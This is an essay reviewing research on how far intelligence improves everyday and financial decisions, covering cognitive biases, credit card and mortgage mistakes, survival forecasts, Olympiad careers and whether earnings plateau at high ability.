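Still, this is weak support for Smith. Most of the questions are about whether something happened at any time in ten years. Nearly everyone throws out food at some point, so the answers don't show whether someone does it yearly or weekly. People with more money also buy more food, so they have more to waste. A sample of 360 can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.15 or more, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

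The inventory also counts divorce as a mishap, though it may be the best way out of a bad marriage. Geisler and Allwood (2015), in *Competence and Quality in Real-Life Decision Making*, object that the inventory ignores people's reasons and how they feel about the result. Among the 175 Swedish adults they tested, those who had avoided more mishaps reported fewer daily hassles (a correlation of −0.31) but were not clearly more satisfied with their lives.

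### Mistakes with borrowed money

Financial records avoid some of these problems because they show what people did, and sometimes one of their options was plainly wrong. Agarwal and Mazumder (2010), in *Cognitive Abilities and Household Financial Decision Making*, matched the test scores of people who had served in the US military with a lender's records from 2000 to 2002.

Agarwal and Mazumder's first example is a credit card trap. Cardholders moved a debt to a new card, which charged little interest on that debt for six to nine months but a high rate on new purchases. The card company put each payment towards the transferred debt first, so new purchases kept running up interest. People who paid for their purchases every month could avoid that interest by making them on the old card. Agarwal and Mazumder followed 480 cardholders for six months to see who worked this out. The chance of working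 it out was 24 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of test score. Everyone above the 70th percentile eventually did, while most people below the 50th did not. Since 2009, US law has made card companies put anything above the minimum payment towards the debt with the highest interest rate first, so people who fall into the trap lose less money.

The second example concerns loans secured on a home. Borrowers estimated what their homes were worth, and the lender then made its own estimate. If the two estimates put the loan in different price bands, the lender could offer a higher rate than its price list showed for that home. Borrowers could see both the list and the offer, so they could decline and apply again with a better estimate. About 14% of the 1,380 borrowers accepted a loan after such a mismatch. This raised their interest rate by 2.69 percentage points on average,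 or nearly $4,000 over a five-year loan of $50,000. Borrowers who scored one standard deviation higher on the test were about 11 percentage points less likely to make this mistake.

Mathematics scores predicted both decisions better than verbal scores did. When Agarwal and Mazumder analyzed the parts of the exam together, people who scored one standard deviation higher on either of the two main mathematics tests had a 12 to 14 percentage point higher chance of escaping the credit card trap, while verbal scores made almost no difference. For the home loans, vocabulary helped slightly and mathematics helped more.

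Knowledge may replace some of this ability, since someone who has read about the credit card trap doesn't have to work it out. Li, Gao and colleagues, mainly at Columbia University, compared the two in *Sound credit scores and financial decisions despite cognitive aging* (2015). They tested 478 Americans aged 18 to 86 online and obtained their credit scores, which lenders use to judge how reliably someone repays. After allowing for age, sex, education and income, people who were one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, had credit scores 22 points higher on average. The same difference in financial knowledge went with scores 47 points higher. Credit scores in the sample had a standard deviation of 107.

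Intelligent people probably also learn about finance more easily, so controlling for financial knowledge would hide part of what intelligence contributes. When Li and colleagues controlled for general knowledge instead, the figure for fluid intelligence was 33 points rather than 22. Adding measures of patience and attitudes to risk lowered the 22-point figure to 16, which was no longer statistically significant. But that six-point drop is well within the uncertainty of these estimates, so it doesn't show that intelligent people have better credit merely because they are more patient.

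Teaching people more is also an easier way to improve their decisions than raising their intelligence. Older people in the study scored lower on fluid intelligence but higher on financial knowledge, and their credit scores were higher on average.

### Judging one's own chances of survival

Predictions about one's own life involve numbers, but they are less like a loan calculation. The economist Chris Dawson's *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (2025) uses a survey that repeatedly asked people over 50 in England how likely they were to live to a certain age, such as 75 or 85. It compares the answers of 3,946 people with official life tables, which give the average chance of survival for people of each age. People in the lowest 2.5% of IQ made errors more than twice as large as those of people in the highest 2.5%, according to the University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter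 people make better decisions* (2025). ScienceBlog's *Higher IQ Predicts Better Life Decisions* gives the predicted errors as 26 percentage points for someone two standard deviations below average IQ and 12 for someone two above.

Dawson tested whether intelligence causes better forecasts or merely accompanies another advantage, such as a good school. He used Mendelian randomization, which relies on chance differences in the genes children inherit from their parents. Researchers combine many small genetic differences into a score that partly predicts IQ. Schooling and illness cannot change which genes a person inherited. So if people with higher genetic scores make smaller forecasting errors, and the genes affect those errors only through intelligence, then intelligence is part of the cause.

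The headline twofold ratio appears to come from this genetic method, which implies that errors shrink by about 18% for each standard deviation of IQ. In the same data, errors shrink by only about 10% for each standard deviation of people's actual test scores. At that rate, the lowest group's errors would be about one and a half times those of the highest group.

Noise in the cognitive tests could explain the difference, because it weakens the direct comparison. But the genetic method can exaggerate the effect of IQ. PsyPost's *How well can genetic scores predict IQ* reports that such scores typically have a correlation of only about 0.25 with IQ. The method estimates the effect of IQ by dividing the effect of the genetic score by this correlation, which multiplies it by about four. If the same genes also reduced errors by 1% through personality, or because parents who carry them raise their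 children differently, the estimate would wrongly attribute about an extra 4% reduction to intelligence. Dawson controlled for the parents' education and occupation, which should limit the bias from upbringing but cannot rule it out.

The life tables may also be wrong for some people. *Childhood IQ and survival to 79*, a study of Scots who took an intelligence test at 11, found that about 45% of the lowest-scoring fifth were alive at 79, compared with 65% of the highest fifth. People in Dawson's sample were on average about six percentage points more pessimistic than the tables. A low scorer who correctly expects to die early will therefore tend to be further from the table than a high scorer who correctly expects a long life, even if both know their own prospects equally well. Dawson reduced this problem by adjusting for health, lifestyle and genes linked to longevity. The problem also cannot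 explain the whole result, because people with lower IQs made larger errors in both the optimistic and the pessimistic direction, as Dawson told Dolan (2025) in *People with higher intelligence make more accurate predictions about their lifespan*.

A better forecast helps only people who act on it. Dawson told Dolan that, in early results from a follow-up study, high-IQ people who expected to live longer saved more for retirement, while low-IQ people's savings were unrelated to how long they expected to live. If this result holds up, intelligence helps people both make better forecasts and use them. Dawson said he had no evidence on younger people or on other kinds of forecast.

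### Choices that hide a calculation

These results suggest that ability helps in daily life mainly when a choice involves a calculation that isn't obvious. Avoiding the credit card trap, for example, means solving a small arithmetic problem to decide which card to use in a shop. If ability helps only with such problems, Smith's contrast between formal and informal tasks still holds, and everyday life contains more formal tasks than people notice.

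Agarwal and Mazumder provide some evidence for this reading from a large survey of Americans over 50. Each extra correct answer on a three-question mathematics test was associated with about $100,000 more wealth. It was also associated with less difficulty managing money and reading maps, but not with less difficulty buying groceries, taking medicine, making phone calls or preparing meals.

However, two other tests, of memory and basic mental functioning, did predict difficulty with those four tasks in nearly every case, though both had little connection with wealth. So other mental abilities matter for tasks that need little mathematics. The test of mental functioning asks for the date and the name of the president, so it probably identifies people with dementia rather than separating average shoppers from brilliant ones. The survey also didn't ask whether people shopped for groceries well,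 only whether they could do it at all, which nearly everyone can.

Several of the Pittsburgh results don't fit that interpretation well. The less competent half were far more likely to have had more than five speeding tickets (8.1% against 1.2%) and to have cheated on a long-term partner (34.9% against 7.2%), and neither involves much arithmetic. The more competent half were more likely to have run up over $5,000 of credit card debt, perhaps because lenders offered them more credit.

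How researchers choose what to study also favours the hidden-calculation reading. Agarwal and Mazumder deliberately looked for "clean" mistakes, where everyone can agree on the right choice, and such choices usually involve a calculation. Nobody can identify as clearly who took the wrong job or married the wrong person. Ability might help just as much with those decisions without leaving a record that researchers could score.

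This interpretation fits the evidence on borrowing well, but it is unproven for everyday decisions in general. If it is right, a person or machine that is good only at mathematics could still improve many everyday decisions, provided they recognised which ones involved a calculation.

### How much is education, income or family?

People with high test scores also tend to have more schooling, more money and better-off parents, any of which could improve decisions. *Gains in Life Expectancy Associated with Higher Education in Men* cites a correlation of about 0.55 between IQ and years of education in the United States. Gottfredson, in *g Theory*, recalls that her fellow sociologists in the 1970s thought intelligence predicted success only because it passed parents' advantages on to their children.

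Controlling for these advantages made almost no difference to Agarwal and Mazumder's figures, but their data on education came from around the time people joined the military, and they had no information about parents. In the Pittsburgh study, controlling for age and status reduced the link between competence and mishaps by about two-fifths, mostly because of status. That study measured status crudely, by the type of organisation through which each person had volunteered.

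Statistical controls can also remove part of the effect of intelligence. If intelligence helps someone finish university, and university teaches them to read a loan agreement, then intelligence has improved their decisions through education. Comparing only people with equal education would leave out that improvement.

Comparing siblings is a better check, because they share parents and much of their upbringing. In another part of their study, Agarwal and Mazumder used a survey that asked Americans how much extra they would need to wait a month for a $1,000 prize. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the test asked for about $44 less, and among siblings the difference was about $52. *Intelligence and all-cause mortality in the 6-Day Sample* compares Scottish children tested in 1947 with their siblings. The risk of death was about 22% lower for each additional standard deviation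 of IQ, after allowing for what the family shared. Family background therefore can't fully explain either result. But asking for less money to wait is only arguably a better decision, and survival depends on the body as well as on choices.

### Nobody has measured lunch

None of these studies measures how well truly trivial choices, such as where to eat or what to watch, turn out. Researchers have good reason to prefer decisions about mortgages and medicines, where mistakes do harm. But as a result, most of the evidence that intelligence helps comes from decisions with substantial stakes, while the evidence that it doesn't comes from a few survey questions about wasted food and unwatched films.

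A proper test would also need many people. Suppose intelligence has a true correlation of 0.1 with skill at choosing films, and researchers use an ability test and a single satisfaction rating as noisy as those in the earlier film example. They would observe a correlation of about 0.05 and need roughly 2,900 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Averaging ten ratings per person would raise the observed correlation to about 0.09 and reduce the number of people needed to around 1,100, still three times as many as took part in Pittsburgh.

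## Why do intelligent people still make ordinary errors of judgement?

Records of loans and mishaps show that someone decided badly, but rarely why. Psychologists have looked for the reasons by giving people short problems that often lead to a particular wrong answer. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began this work around 1970 and called the predictable errors biases. Keith Stanovich and Richard West later found that intelligent people still show these biases on many of the best-known problems.

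### Which errors does ability prevent?

Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, compared university students' answers with their scores on the SAT, an American college entrance exam that works much like an intelligence test. In seven studies, students with high and low scores were about equally prone to a long list of biases. In a further experiment, high scorers did better at avoiding a few others. The table gives some of each:

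| Bias | Example | Do high scorers avoid it more? |
|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | Liking mince labelled 75% lean more than the same mince labelled 25% fat | No |
| Anchoring | Guessing too high after seeing an irrelevant high number | No |
| Sunk-cost effect | Sitting through a bad film because the ticket was expensive | No |
| Myside bias | Judging evidence more kindly when it supports one's own opinion | No |
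| Denominator neglect | Preferring 8 chances in 100 of a prize to 1 chance in 10 | Yes |
| Belief bias | Accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is true | Yes |

Even where intelligence helps, it helps modestly. *What intelligence tests miss* (Stanovich and West, 2014) reports correlations of roughly 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and various tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning.

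Of the errors listed, myside bias probably matters most in ordinary arguments. When people write down reasons for and against something they have an opinion on, they usually produce more for their own side. Stanovich (2013) reports that intelligence makes very little difference to this imbalance.

The absence of a link may depend on how the researchers posed the problems. In a typical framing study, each student sees only one version of a problem. One problem describes a disease that will kill 600 people unless the government acts. Some students choose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600. Others choose between letting 400 die for certain and a one-third chance that nobody dies. The two pairs of options are the same, but people tend to prefer the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

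In an earlier experiment, Stanovich and West showed the same students both wordings. Most then chose consistently, and these students had higher SAT scores than the rest. Ability also mattered in a problem about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. The students ranked eight statements about her by probability, including that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller and a feminist. The longer statement cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Of the 150 students, 121 ranked the longer statement higher, and their SAT scores averaged 82 points below those of the other 29. That gap is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.28.

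In everyday life, people seldom see both versions of a choice side by side. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (Berthet and de Gardelle, 2023) quotes Kahneman's remark that "much of life resembles a between-subjects experiment", in which each person sees only one version. A shopper sees mince labelled "75% lean" but not the equivalent label, "25% fat". Intelligence may therefore do little to improve many everyday choices, because people have no cue that there is anything to work out. This would explain Smith's impression of Tao, but it wouldn't limit an AI assistant that routinely rewrote every label both ways.

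The evidence for this explanation is mixed, though. *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases* (Aczel, Bago and colleagues, 2015) reports that framing effects are consistently weaker when people see both versions. Berthet and de Gardelle cite other experiments in which biases did not shrink in this way.

### Noticing, knowing how, and keeping at it

Stanovich's *Overcoming Miserly Processing* argues that people avoid these errors only if they notice that their first answer may be wrong, have the knowledge to find a better one, and hold off the first answer long enough to work the better one out.

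A well-known question shows why people need to notice when their first answer is wrong. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents. Students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard can all do that sum, yet Stanovich and West note that many of them answered 10 cents.

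Intelligence tests are poor at detecting this kind of failure because people who take them already know that the questions are hard. The commentary *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* distinguishes the ability to think analytically from the willingness to do it. An intelligence test measures how well someone thinks when trying hard, and is a weaker measure of how hard they usually try.

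Intelligent people sometimes make errors because they lack the relevant knowledge. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a certain virus, and a test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5% of people who don't have it. When asked how likely it is that a randomly chosen person who tests positive has the virus, people most often answer 95%. Among 1,000 people, about 50 healthy ones will test positive along with the one who is infected, so the chance is about 2%. An intelligent person who has never learned to count the healthy people who test positive can think about the problem for a long time and still answer 95%.

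When Stanovich and West gave students a version of this problem about AIDS, those who answered above 90% had higher SAT scores than those who answered below 10%. The researchers counted every answer below 10% as correct, so some students who answered low may have been lucky. A student who ignored the test result and repeated the figure of one in 1,000 would have been counted as correct.

Other problems mainly require effort. One example is the argument that all mammals walk, whales are mammals, and therefore whales walk. The logic is valid, but the conclusion is false. To judge only the logic, people must ignore what they know about whales while they check it. In two of Stanovich and West's experiments, success on problems like this correlated with SAT scores at 0.47 and 0.41, the highest correlations for any task they used. Their account predicts this, because intelligence tests also require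 people to keep several things in mind and ignore distractions.

Other researchers doubt that the three requirements are so separate. *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* cites work by Jakub Šrol and Wim De Neys in which knowledge of logical principles was the best predictor of whether people detected a bias. So people who know a rule well may be the ones who notice when they are about to break it. Thompson (2018) argues that more able people may also have better first thoughts, and so have less to correct. In her experiments, people judged some problems by statistics and others by stereotypes. When the two conflicted, the more able people were better at judging by the statistics, even under a strict deadline that left little time to reconsider.

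In *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences*, Jackson, Kleitman and colleagues (2016) question whether some people are better than others at detecting their own errors. They think people differ in how confident they generally feel and how sure they need to be before they act. They gave 250 students seven tasks that tested for bias. The best performers were good at abstract reasoning puzzles, tended to feel less confident, and needed more certainty before committing themselves. On this view, a cautious person checks right answers as often as wrong ones, which prevents some mistakes but takes longer. Caution might be easier to teach than intelligence.

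Better thinkers can also make more consistent errors. In *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias*, Ferreira, Assunção and Seruti (2023) asked 80 students to estimate probabilities, such as the chance that someone was an engineer, given a description of the person and the number of engineers in the group. Students who did well on questions like the one about the bat and ball gave more accurate estimates, but their errors leaned more in one direction. The other students' larger errors partly cancelled out across the six problems, but that wouldn't help someone making a single decision.

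### Are the tests too noisy?

Low correlations could also come from poor tests. Psychologists have often measured a bias with a single question, which people can get right by luck. Jackson and colleagues note that bias tasks tend to have relatively low reliability. Low reliability shrinks the observed correlation, which is roughly the true correlation multiplied by √(reliability₁ × reliability₂), where the two reliabilities are those of the tests being correlated.

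*The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (Berthet, 2021) cites a study that combined 15 classic problems into one score, with a reliability of 0.48. Unreliable scores shrink the observed correlation, which equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.9, that square root is 0.66, and a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.33. Two sets of 13 problems written by Aczel and colleagues had reliabilities of 0.37 and 0.23, so the same true correlation would appear as 0.29 and 0.23. A fairly strong link between intelligence and performance on these problems could therefore look as weak as those Stanovich and West report.

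Researchers have since built longer tests with several questions for each bias. Berthet and de Gardelle reviewed 108 studies covering 41 biases. Of the 78 studies that used several questions per bias, only 14 reported how reliable the scores were. Most of the reported figures were above 0.70, the usual standard, although researchers may be less inclined to publish bad ones. The final column of this table applies the formula to some of them, again with a reliability of 0.9 for the intelligence test:

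| Bias | Reported reliability | How a true correlation of 0.5 would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome bias (judging a decision by its result) | 0.65 to 0.91 | 0.38 to 0.45 |
| Anchoring | 0.48 to 0.77 | 0.33 to 0.42 |
| Framing effect | 0.17 to 0.85 | 0.20 to 0.44 |
| Sunk-cost effect | 0.03 to 0.76 | 0.08 to 0.41 |

Noise could hide most of a real link between intelligence and bias in the worst tests of framing and sunk costs, but not in the better tests, and Stankov himself doesn't think noise is the whole explanation. *Overemphasized “g”* (Stankov, 2017) describes a study in which he and two colleagues used satisfactory measures of seven biases. The biases could be summarised by two factors, whose average correlation with intelligence was only 0.17. Even if the bias scores had a reliability of just 0.7, correcting for noise would raise this only to 0.21. The biases were also nearly unrelated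 to one another, with an average correlation of 0.06, so people who fell for one were hardly more likely to fall for another.

Other sets of tasks give much higher correlations. In one of their earlier experiments, Stanovich and West added up students' results on seven tasks, and the total correlated at 0.55 with SAT scores, although no single task had exceeded 0.41. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, 2021) found a correlation of 0.54 between general intelligence and what several tests of rationality had in common, using a statistical method that removes much of the noise. The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference from Stankov's result. Stanovich and West's total included logic and statistics problems, while Stankov's seven biases included anchoring, hindsight and sunk costs.

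A correlation of 0.55 is substantial, but ordinary mental tests would produce a higher one. Stankov cites an average correlation of 0.29 between pairs of such tests. If a general factor accounts for all of that overlap, the total of seven tests would correlate about 0.86 with the factor. This comparison somewhat favours the mental tests, because the 0.55 is a correlation with the SAT, which measures the general factor imperfectly. University students also vary less in ability than the whole population, which lowers correlations. Stanovich and West maintain that a considerable gap remains after correcting for both measurement error and this narrow range. The evidence supports them on anchoring and similar biases, but much less on errors in logic and statistics.

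### The same logic with cards and with beer

In the 1960s, the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle that lets researchers change how familiar a problem is while keeping its logic the same. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

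The correct cards to turn over are the A, because the number behind it might not be 3, and the 7, because an A behind it would break the rule. The D doesn't matter, and neither does the 3, since the rule allows any letter to go with a 3. Typically fewer than one person in ten chooses the A and the 7. Most choose the A and the 3, or the A alone.

Now suppose each card has a customer's drink on one side and their age on the other, and the cards show beer, cola, 25 and 17. The rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 21. Most people correctly turn over the beer and the 17, although the logic is identical.

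In 1998 Stanovich and West published three studies, with more than 800 participants, that tested whether ability matters more for arbitrary rules than for social ones. Results from one group of students show the usual pattern:

| Rule | Students who solved it | How much higher their average SAT score was |
|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary rule about travel destinations | 17 of 214 (8%) | 83 points |
| Beer drinkers must be over 21 | 143 of 215 (67%) | 36 points |
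| A manager must approve any sale over $30 | 127 of 214 (59%) | 9 points |

Ability probably mattered so little for the social rules because people already know what a cheat looks like, so their first thought leads them to the logically correct cards. With an arbitrary rule, their first thought is to pick the cards that the rule mentions, and they have to overrule it. The social rules weren't too easy to show a larger effect of ability, since a third or more of the students got them wrong.

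However, the contrast is less impressive than the SAT gaps suggest. The 83-point gap compares an exceptional group of only 17 students with everyone else. Across all the students, the three correlations are about 0.22, 0.16 and 0.04, so the results for the travel and beer rules are not far apart.

Later studies had mixed results. *Individual Differences in Deductive Reasoning* (2004) found no link between ability and success on this kind of puzzle in two experiments, but did find one in a third. It attributes this to the link appearing mainly among people of fairly high ability, as one would expect if the puzzle is too hard for most others. Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2011) gave 112 people 70 such puzzles, which gives a far less noisy measure than one or two would. Participants solved puzzles about social exchanges and safety precautions more often and faster than arbitrary ones, but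 general intelligence predicted success even on the social and safety puzzles.

Familiarity therefore helps nearly everyone, and probably reduces the advantage of ability without removing it. That complicates Smith's contrast, because the beer problem is as formal as the one about letters and numbers. People may gain little from extra intelligence when choosing lunch because they have done it thousands of times, whereas few have chosen a career more than once or twice.

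### Skills that stay where people learned them

People can become very good at a complicated practical task without scoring well on intelligence tests. *A Day at the Races* (Ceci and Liker, 1986) studied 30 men who had been going to harness races for years. It classed 14 of them as experts because they could use the facts in a racing programme to predict very accurately which horses the crowd would favour. All 30 then judged the odds for 50 pairs of unnamed horses. The experts combined as many as seven facts, and the weight they gave to one fact depended on the others. Their average IQ was close to 100, about the same as the non-experts', and IQ was unrelated to how complex a man's reasoning was.

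This comes closer to a fair test than Smith's example of Tao, because the men differed in IQ but all had long practice. But critics, notably Douglas Detterman and Kathleen Spry in a 1988 reply, objected to the small sample and the statistics. To be statistically significant, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 with 30 people and about 0.53 with only the 14 experts, so the study could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.3. The study doesn't show that the experts were good at picking winners, because the men were predicting odds, which depend on how other people bet. It also doesn't show whether the more intelligent men had needed fewer years to become experts.

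In a much larger study, *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Nature, 2025), the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo and their colleagues tested the arithmetic of 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. The researchers posed as customers and bought odd amounts of goods. For example, a child might sell 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, and take a 200-rupee note. The child has to work out that the goods cost 37 rupees and the change is 163.

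Nearly all the children handled such sales well, usually doing the arithmetic in their heads. But they struggled when the researchers gave them school-style sums that were no harder. Memorised prices, help from other people and the greater rewards of getting a sale right did not explain the difference.

The researchers also tested 471 children from nearby schools who had never sold anything. These children did better on simple school sums, but only 1% of them could solve a market problem that more than a third of the working children solved. The children without selling experience relied on slow written methods and had trouble combining several operations.

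Both groups were doing arithmetic, which has answers anyone can check, so even formal skills may not carry over from one setting to another. If children who multiply weights by prices all day can't do the same sum on paper, skill at proofs may do little to help someone choose a restaurant. But the study compares children with different practice, not different intelligence. The link between mathematics scores and avoiding the credit card trap also suggests that adults may transfer more of what they know.

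### Does a large prize help?

Perhaps people make these errors because little depends on the answer. The economists Benjamin Enke, Uri Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (2023) with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. They used problems that test four kinds of error, including Wason's cards and questions like the bat-and-ball problem. They compared answers given for no bonus, a bonus of the usual size in such experiments, and one worth more than a month's income.

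The very large bonus made students spend about 40% longer on the problems, as one would expect if people weigh the benefit of thinking against the effort it takes. But their accuracy improved only slightly on some problems and not at all on others, and the biases remained strong on all of them. Aczel and colleagues cite an earlier review by Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth that also found limited benefits from payment.

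So lack of effort is not the main cause of these errors, at least on problems with correct answers. Stanovich's account suggests why extra time helped so little. A student who sees nothing wrong with 10 cents will spend another minute growing more confident in that answer, and one who never learned how to use the false positives in the virus problem won't work out the method just because the prize is bigger.

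Outside the laboratory, high stakes lead people to take more time and seek help, as well as to concentrate. Someone buying a house can spend weeks deciding, ask friends who have bought one, and pay a surveyor to check for damp. More intelligent people may be better at finding such help, but a short laboratory test would not measure this advantage.

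## Do the gains from intelligence level off among the most able people?

Forecasts that AI will far outperform people extrapolate beyond the most able person alive, so the most informative evidence is how results change with ability among the most able people. If results stop improving somewhere between an IQ of 120 and an IQ of 160, they could start improving again beyond 160, but that would be surprising. Most studies of everyday decisions report a single correlation for everyone they tested, and few of those people are near the top, so the correlation can be high even if the most able people gain nothing from their last twenty IQ points.

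To find out whether the gains from intelligence level off, researchers have to compare the average results of people with different high scores, using a test hard enough to tell those people apart. A separate correlation for very able people isn't enough, because it can be lower even if the gains stay constant. Suppose results improve by half a standard deviation for each standard deviation of ability, at every level. If ability and luck follow bell curves, the correlation is 0.5 in the whole population but only about 0.18 among the ablest 1%, because those people differ little in ability while luck varies as much as ever.

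People in the top 1% can differ widely in IQ. The group starts at about 135, and one person in 10,000 scores above about 156. That gap of about 21 points is as large as the gap between an average person and someone with an IQ of 121.

### Olympiad scores and later mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which each country enters up to six school students. They try to solve six new problems worth seven points each. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, traced the careers of 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. The average score was 16 out of 42. This table shows how later achievements varied with the score, after allowing for the year and the country:

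| Achievement | All participants | Difference that goes with ten more points |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 22% | 10 percentage points higher |
| Mathematics publications | about 3 each | about 30% more |
| Citations of those publications | about 34 each | about 50% more |
| Invited speaker at the International Congress of Mathematicians | 1% | 1 percentage point higher |
| Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics | 0.2% | 0.3 percentage points higher |

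Ten more points raise the average chance of a doctorate by about half and double the chance of speaking at the congress. Some of this contrast is arithmetic, because a small shift in a bell curve always has its largest proportional effect far out in the tail, so it doesn't show that the returns to ability get steeper. But the returns clearly continue, even among teenagers who were already among the best in their countries.

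Among medallists who went on to a doctorate in mathematics, those with gold also did better than those with silver or bronze. The gold medallists in this group were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with doctorates from the ten leading mathematics departments. That ratio depends on very few people, since only about nine participants (0.2%) won a Fields Medal. They include Tao, who won gold in 1988 and the Fields Medal in 2006.

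Points on the hardest problems predicted later achievements better than points on the easier ones, as we would expect from item response theory among people this able.

Agarwal and Gaule use "talent" to mean problem-solving ability in the teenage years, whether innate or gained through practice. Opportunity also matters a great deal. Olympiad participants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics than participants from rich countries with the same score, which is about the difference associated with 16 Olympiad points.

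The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971, covers a wider group. Gifted children of 12 or 13 took the SAT, an exam designed for 17-year-olds. Few came close to full marks, so the exam could separate the very able from the exceptional. In 2005 Jonathan Wai, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on nearly 2,000 participants from the top 1%, twenty years after the test. Those with higher scores at 13 were more likely to have doctorates, patents, high incomes and tenure at a leading university.

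Better schooling could explain some of that, since high scorers get into better universities. In 2008 Gregory Park, Lubinski and Benbow therefore compared people whose highest degrees were at the same level. Among 1,586 participants, those with higher mathematics scores at 13 were still more likely to have a patent or scientific publication.

So in formal work, greater ability still brings gains at the top of the human range, as Smith assumes. It is less clear that general intelligence is responsible, because the Olympiad and the mathematics part of the SAT both measure mathematical skill in particular. In *More than General Intelligence*, Edwards and DeYoung (2026) used two large American surveys to separate *g* from three narrower abilities, one of them a mix of mathematical and verbal skill. Together, the narrower abilities were 30 to 57% as important as *g* for predicting education, income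 and occupation. An Olympiad gold medallist may owe much of their advantage over a bronze medallist to a narrower ability like this, which would be of little use in everyday decisions.

### Is there a score beyond which more ability stops helping?

Many people believe that intelligence helps only up to a point, often put at an IQ of about 120, and that other qualities decide who does well beyond it. In 2021, Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris tested this idea using four long-running studies that had followed a total of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain, some since 1957. For each of many outcomes in education, work, health and social life, they checked whether the data fit a straight line better than a curve that could flatten or turn down at high scores.

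Brown, Wai and Chabris found that people with higher ability in youth tended to do better on most outcomes. Most of the relationships were either positive and linear or too weak to matter much, and almost none curved enough to be important. They found no score beyond which more ability stopped helping, and virtually no sign that it did harm.

This counts against a threshold at 120, but Smith could still be right. Ability accounted for between 0.2% and about a quarter of the variation, depending on the outcome. The benefits of ability therefore differ enormously from one part of life to another, even if they seldom level off. If choosing lunch is among the outcomes least related to ability, extra ability makes little difference to it at any level, not just among the most able.

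The study also provides little evidence about people like Tao. In a typical sample of 48,558 people, fewer than 500 would be in the top 1% and about five in the top 0.01%, so a curve that bent only at an IQ of 150 would look straight.

### The Swedish plateau

The best-known evidence that the gains level off comes from earnings. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, matched the test scores of 59,000 Swedish men at military conscription with their later wages. Better-paid men had higher average scores, but only up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, the average score stayed at about one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The best-paid 1% scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

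Keuschnigg and colleagues suspect that family connections and luck decide who reaches the very top. Their argument about luck draws on a model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, in which an early success makes later successes more likely. *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, a post on the blog Oikofuge, explains the model. Exceptionally able people are rare, so moderately able people who had a lucky start can outnumber them among the biggest winners. For luck to make average ability level off at the top, it must build on itself or occasionally be enormous. If ability and luck both follow bell curves and simply add together, average ability keeps rising with success, however large the role of luck.

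The Swedish study measures how able the highest earners are, but Smith's claim depends on how much more people earn if they are abler. These two relationships can look very different. Imagine 1,000 men, of whom 100 are very able. Suppose 100 of the men become well paid, 40 of them very able, and another ten become extremely well paid, four of them very able. The share of very able men is 40% in both groups, so a graph of ability against pay is flat at the top. Yet a very able man has a 4% chance of becoming extremely well paid, six times the chance for any other man (about 0.7%).

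*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) compared the earnings of about 336,000 Finnish men with their scores on conscription tests. Among the lower 90% of earners, average ability rose with pay in a pattern that closely matched Sweden's. Above that point, it rose more steeply in Finland but levelled off in Sweden. Finnish men at the 90th percentile of earnings scored, on average, eight percentiles higher on the test than men at the 80th, and the top 1% of earners scored a further twelve percentiles higher. Average earnings also rose with ability across the whole range, slightly faster near the top.

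Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Terviö later compared more than 350,000 men each in Norway and Finland, and Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) quotes their summary. In both countries, the top 1% of earners scored about one standard deviation above men with middling pay, while those men scored only half a standard deviation above the lowest-paid 1%. Some high scorers earned very little, but hardly any of the lowest scorers were among the top earners.

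The Swedish plateau does not seem to come from a ceiling in the test scores. The Swedish and Finnish armed forces both summarise results on a nine-point scale. The top point covers everyone more than 1.75 standard deviations above average, about 4% of people, so a man with an IQ of 127 gets the same mark as one with an IQ of 160. This ceiling would hide any differences among exceptionally able men, but Terviö got almost the same curve from finer scores. He also notes that the share of Swedish men with the top mark falls steeply among the best-paid 3%, which a ceiling cannot explain.

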